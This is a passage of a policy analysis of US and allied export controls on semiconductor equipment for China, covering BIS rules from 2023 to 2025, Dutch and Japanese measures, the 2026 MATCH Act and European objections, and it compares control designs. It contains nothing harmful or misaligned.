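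The new rule removed 3B090, the list of deposition tools BIS had created a year earlier, and moved its contents into an older entry, 3B001. BIS said this would make compliance and enforcement easier around the world, since it expected other countries to adopt the same controls. The rule also extended the licence requirement from China to other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Venezuela, which lets officials see some of the tools that might reach China indirectly.

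BIS added many new tools to 3B001 and its companion entry, 3B002. Some matter at 7 nm, such as machines that deposit carbon hard masks, the tough films that protect fine patterns during etching. Many others do not, including etching tools for gate-all-around transistors, the successors to FinFETs, and equipment for making, inspecting and protecting EUV masks, which SMIC could not use because it had no EUV machine. BIS said the United States had to "regulate the next increment of semiconductor development". That is sensible if the aim is to preserve a lead, but it does little about a 7 nm line that is already running.

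The rule also narrowed some of the old descriptions. 3B090 had covered equipment "capable of" a task, but the new text often covers only equipment "designed" for it. One commenter had pointed out that chipmakers had used tools of the restricted type to deposit tungsten at 90 nm and coarser for more than two decades, and BIS agreed that "capable of" could unintentionally cover machines for older chips. The change was fair to suppliers, but SMIC had reached 7 nm largely with machines that serve several nodes, and a narrower description is more likely to exclude those.

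Listing a tool required its supplier to apply to BIS for a licence but did not ban its sale. BIS would normally refuse a licence for a fab making chips beyond the October 2022 thresholds. If the buyer made only older chips and no other restriction on end use or end user applied, BIS would decide case by case. The decision therefore depended on what the buyer said it would make.

### Sorting scanners by alignment

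The new rule's most important change concerned lithography, which the October 2022 list had left out. BIS sorted immersion DUV scanners by dedicated chuck overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine can align a new pattern with one it has already printed on the same wafer. (The chuck is the plate that holds the wafer.) This was a good measure because the best immersion scanners all print lines of about the same width, and a fab that builds one layer from several exposures depends on alignment.

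| Overlay | Example from ASML | US treatment from November 2023 | Dutch treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | Listed, with the usual allowance for American content | Licence needed since September 2023 |
| More than 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | NXT:1980Di | Listed, with no allowance for American content if the machine is for an advanced fab | Licence needed since September 2024 |
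| More than 2.4 nm | Older models | Not in this part of the list | No licence under these rules |

BIS introduced a new rule for scanners in the middle band. It cut the usual 25 per cent allowance for American parts to zero when the machine was going to an advanced fab, so a single controlled American part brought a Dutch machine under US law. The NXT:1980Di, with an overlay of 1.6 nm, falls in this band. Patel and colleagues had complained that ASML could still sell this family of scanners.

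BIS's new provision therefore covered the right scanner, but ASML could still sell it to a Chinese company that said it would make 28 nm chips. If SMIC was misleading suppliers about its 28 nm lines, as Patel and colleagues alleged, the new provision had the same weakness as the old one.

The zero allowance did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. An ally could therefore avoid US licensing of its companies' sales by adopting the control itself. The Netherlands did so in September 2024 by requiring Dutch licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The change did more to improve relations between the Dutch and US governments than to reduce China's supply of the machines. ASML said it would now apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington and expected no effect on its finances.

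The rule loosened the controls in one respect. A commenter had pointed out that no ally restricted its own citizens' work for Chinese fabs as the United States did. BIS responded by exempting US persons who work for companies based in the United States or in closely allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer at ASML could again work on a foreign machine in an advanced Chinese fab without a US licence for the work, though the machine and its parts might still need one. The exemption helped allied companies but reduced the leverage the United States had gained by restricting who could service the machines.

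China's purchases did not fall after the rule took effect on 17 November 2023. In each of the first two quarters of 2024, China accounted for 49 per cent of ASML's system sales. Many of the machines China bought went to makers of older chips, and some were late deliveries of earlier orders. The totals do not reveal any effect the rule had on SMIC.

### Letters to suppliers and the Dutch measures

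In December 2023 Raimondo promised the "strongest action possible" over the Huawei chip. By then her department had apparently already acted. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the department had sent dozens of letters late in 2023 suspending American suppliers' permission to sell to SMIC South, the subsidiary with SMIC's most advanced plant. Entegris, which makes chipmaking materials and parts, stopped shipments worth millions of dollars. The letters were very likely linked to the phone, because SMIC South runs the campus where SMIC made the Kirin 9000s.

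CSIS had described the October 2022 rule as effectively prohibiting all American shipments to that plant, but the letters show that a year later suppliers still had permission that the department could suspend. Some probably held licences issued before the rule, since licences generally last four years. If so, SMIC was still legally receiving some American materials while it made the first Mate 60 Pro chips, and the attrition that Allen expected had barely begun. This supports the view that the rule was too weak in its first year, and it also makes that year a poor test of what a complete cut-off would do.

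Huawei released two more N+2 processors in 2024, so the letters did not stop production at the plant. SMIC may have used stocks or found other suppliers, since the letters bound only American companies and Japanese companies are strong in chipmaking materials.

At about the same time, the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's licence to export two immersion scanners, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. It had planned to let ASML deliver its better immersion scanners until the end of 2023, but it acted shortly before that deadline. ASML said the revocation affected a small number of customers in China. Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked for some of these shipments to stop. In August 2024 Bloomberg also reported that the Dutch government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences to service machines in China. ASML kept servicing machines there, and American lawmakers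 were still trying to restrict this work in 2026.

Japan had less to add, because its main controls took effect just before the phone appeared. According to TrendForce, they covered 23 categories of equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. In 2024 Japan added a few items, including technology for gate-all-around transistors. Like much of the American rule, the transistor control targeted a generation of chips that SMIC had not reached.

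### Intel, Qualcomm and the December 2024 rule

In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked some of the licences under which Intel and Qualcomm had supplied Huawei with processors for laptops and phones. The decision followed Republican anger the month before over a Huawei laptop with a new Intel chip. It did not restrict SMIC's tools, and it probably gave SMIC more work. A year later Huawei was selling a laptop with a processor made on SMIC's N+2 process. This is a small example of the argument that the controls backfire, although the laptop had an older kind of chip.

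On 2 December 2024 BIS issued its largest package of controls since the original 2022 rule. It added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, more than a hundred of them toolmakers. It restricted 24 more types of equipment and three kinds of software, and introduced the first controls on high-bandwidth memory. Reuters reported that American lawmakers had linked several of the listed chipmakers, such as SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn, to Huawei. The listings were therefore partly a response to the network that produced the Mate 60 Pro's successors, but BIS presented the package as a measure against China's advanced chipmaking in general.

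The package gave the fab controls their own foreign direct product rule. This extended US law to foreign-made equipment bound for certain listed companies, including SMIC, if the equipment was made with American technology or contained even one chip made with it, as almost every modern machine does. The rule was a response to a workaround that Patel and colleagues had described two months earlier, in which American toolmakers shipped from Malaysia and Singapore. Equipment from those countries, and from South Korea, Taiwan and Israel, now needed a licence.

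BIS, however, exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. BIS thus closed the route American companies were using but left regulation of the two most important foreign suppliers to their own governments. Reuters had described a draft of the exemption in July, so Chinese buyers had four months' notice.

By the end of 2024 the US Commerce Department had partly met three of the seven demands in the House Republicans' letter of September 2023: fewer licences for Huawei, the withdrawal of existing ones, and a foreign direct product rule for SMIC. It had not imposed blocking sanctions, barred imports of SMIC's chips or announced charges against executives.

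### The pause of 2025 and 2026

The yearly updates stopped when Donald Trump returned to office. According to ChinaTalk, the United States has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, and the administration has considered relaxing some of them.

The department did take some smaller steps. In September 2025 it put two Chinese companies on the Entity List for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC subsidiaries. This comes closest to officially confirming what Allen's sources had told him about SMIC's intermediaries, though a listing requires much less proof than a prosecution. Later that month BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company that listed companies own by half or more. The extension was meant to cover unlisted subsidiaries, which Patel and colleagues had complained about, but it would not necessarily cover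 firms that Huawei influences without owning. BIS suspended it in November under the trade truce with China, so it was in force too briefly in 2025 to judge its effect.

These measures had no obvious effect on SMIC's growth. Patel and colleagues expected its advanced capacity to keep rising, and N+3 appeared that November. SMIC might have grown faster without the measures, but the December 2024 package most clearly hurt Huawei's memory supply.

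### Congress and the MATCH Act

Members of Congress then tried to take the decision away from the Commerce Department. On 2 April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*). The committee voted 36 to 8. The Senate sponsors said the bill would close "servicing and entity-specific loopholes" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

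The original bill proposed banning the sale of immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etching tools (which etch very cold wafers) to any buyer in China, whether for older or advanced chips. It also proposed restricting supplies and servicing for every fab belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, according to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. For those fabs, the first draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) prescribed a "policy of denial" for both exports and servicing.

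Lawmakers soon softened it. By the time the bill was in committee they had dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, as Tom's Hardware reported. In June, Michael Baumgartner, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered a revised text as an addition to the annual defence bill. In Baumgartner (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, officials would proceed as follows:

1. Within 90 days they identify "chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and parts that China does not make in volume at comparable quality. The list must include everything in 3B001 and 3B002.
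2. They identify the Chinese factories to restrict. These include any fab that makes advanced chips, and also every Chinese toolmaker.
3. They ask allied governments to adopt controls with the same practical effect.
4. If an ally has not done so within 240 days, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to that ally's equipment. It may extend the deadline once, by 60 days.

Existing foreign-owned fabs in China are exempt, and the whole section expires after five years. Baumgartner also suggests that the department could enforce step four without American officials at Dutch ports by restricting the use of essential components that are already under US law. He lists deep-ultraviolet light sources among these components, and ASML makes its own in San Diego. A Dutch scanner is useless without a light source, so the United States could stop most sales without the Dutch government's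 agreement.

Treating Chinese toolmakers as restricted factories answers the argument that controls speed up self-reliance. BIS had the same concern in 2023, when it wrote that Chinese-made tools could make its end-use controls "obsolete". A ban on foreign scanners gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market, but they will find it harder to serve that market if they also lose foreign lenses, lasers and power supplies. The definition of a chokepoint also focuses the ban on the tools that China is worst at making, where a protected market helps local suppliers least.

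In July lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The proposal gained support in November for a reason unrelated to SMIC. News organisations had linked Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of spying for China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

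On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed to go into the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to act, less than in the June text, and that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. The effect of this concession depends on how often Washington grants permission. Under the June text, officials were expected to judge servicing applications by "the same standard" as exports, which was a presumption of denial. As of 5 December, Congress had not held its final vote.

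### The objections in Europe

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill from passing, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). A day later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could stop ASML from doing any business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

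Members of the Dutch parliament then told their American counterparts in a letter that the bill risked undermining the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own stake because ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German.

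China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and about a fifth in 2026. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). That loss would be painful but not ruinous, so the Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes's description of the bill as "disastrous" for ASML seems exaggerated. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the argument is weaker for scanners than for most equipment because Chinese scanners are so far behind.

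Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had "no leakage", as quoted in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He may be right about leakage, but the bill's sponsors object to sales that European law allows. His point about consent is more serious. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also says the bill's breadth and diplomatic method raise serious questions for European allies. The EUV ban has held SMIC back more than any other measure, and the United States secured it by persuading the Dutch. It could damage that cooperation by imposing a less important restriction on older machines.

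### Which thing to control

The measures since 2022 differ mainly in what makes a licence necessary. Most real rules mix several designs, but each has its own costs.

| What triggers the control | Example | Cost to suppliers | Enforcement | Allied position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End use | October 2022 rule | Low for sales to older fabs, but much checking | Depends on what the seller knows | No equivalent in the Dutch and Japanese controls |
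| Factory | Letters about SMIC South | Loss of one customer's plant | Good for known plants, poor for new ones | Little friction, since the letters bound American suppliers |
| Company | Entity List | Loss of the company's older fabs too | Names are easy to check, and affiliates easy to create | Allies do not apply the US list |
| Tool type across China | MATCH Act's scanner ban | Loss of nearly all Chinese buyers of that tool | A customs officer can check the model | Strong objections when Washington imposes it |
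| Parts and servicing | MATCH Act's servicing licences | Loss of income from machines already sold | Engineers are easy to trace, small parts are not | Strong Dutch objections |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose end-use controls because they do the least damage to ordinary trade, but they place the burden on the companies with the least information. One commenter told BIS that most suppliers of parts and materials could not find out which fab would use their goods, because there were too many layers of buyers in between. BIS acknowledged the difficulty and replied that the controls would have less effect on Chinese companies that were open about what they made. If a distributor knows that some of its goods go to Chinese chip lines of unknown node, it needs a licence for the whole shipment unless it can separate out the rest. The rule is strict as written, but a false statement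 of end use can still defeat it.

Controls on a factory or a company remove most of this guesswork, but they work only as fast as officials can identify new factories and companies to control. For example, SMIC has reportedly licensed N+2 to HLMC. American officials would have had no reason to write to HLMC's suppliers in 2023, and by the time they have enough evidence to act, the fab may already have its machines.

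Banning a type of tool across all of China is the easiest rule to enforce because nobody has to know what the buyer intends. SMIC could not get a scanner by saying it was for 28 nm chips or having it delivered to a neighbouring factory. For lithography, this advantage probably outweighs the drawbacks, since one company makes nearly all the relevant machines and China cannot yet replace them. The case is weaker for etching and deposition, because Chinese toolmakers would take many of the orders that foreign suppliers lost. The ban would still affect many Chinese factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and it would not remove the scanners that SMIC already owns.

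Only controls on parts and servicing affect those machines. By Patel and colleagues' method of counting scanner passes, a fab whose scanners ran 70 per cent of the time instead of 85 would lose about 18 per cent of its output. More frequent breakdowns could also lower yield if alignment drifted between repairs. But if the suppliers' engineers left, Washington would know less about what the fabs are making. When a commenter warned in 2022 that Chinese foundries might resell restricted machines, BIS replied that suppliers usually have staff on site, who make diversion easier to notice. A licence requirement that allowed some visits, on condition that the engineers reported what they saw, might be more useful than a ban.

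Delay weakens any of these controls because it gives Chinese companies time to stock up. They did so with machines before the allied controls of 2023 and with memory before the American deadline of December 2024. If the MATCH Act becomes law at the end of December 2026 with a 150-day grace period, Chinese fabs will have until about the end of May 2027 to buy scanners from any ally that has not restricted sales sooner.
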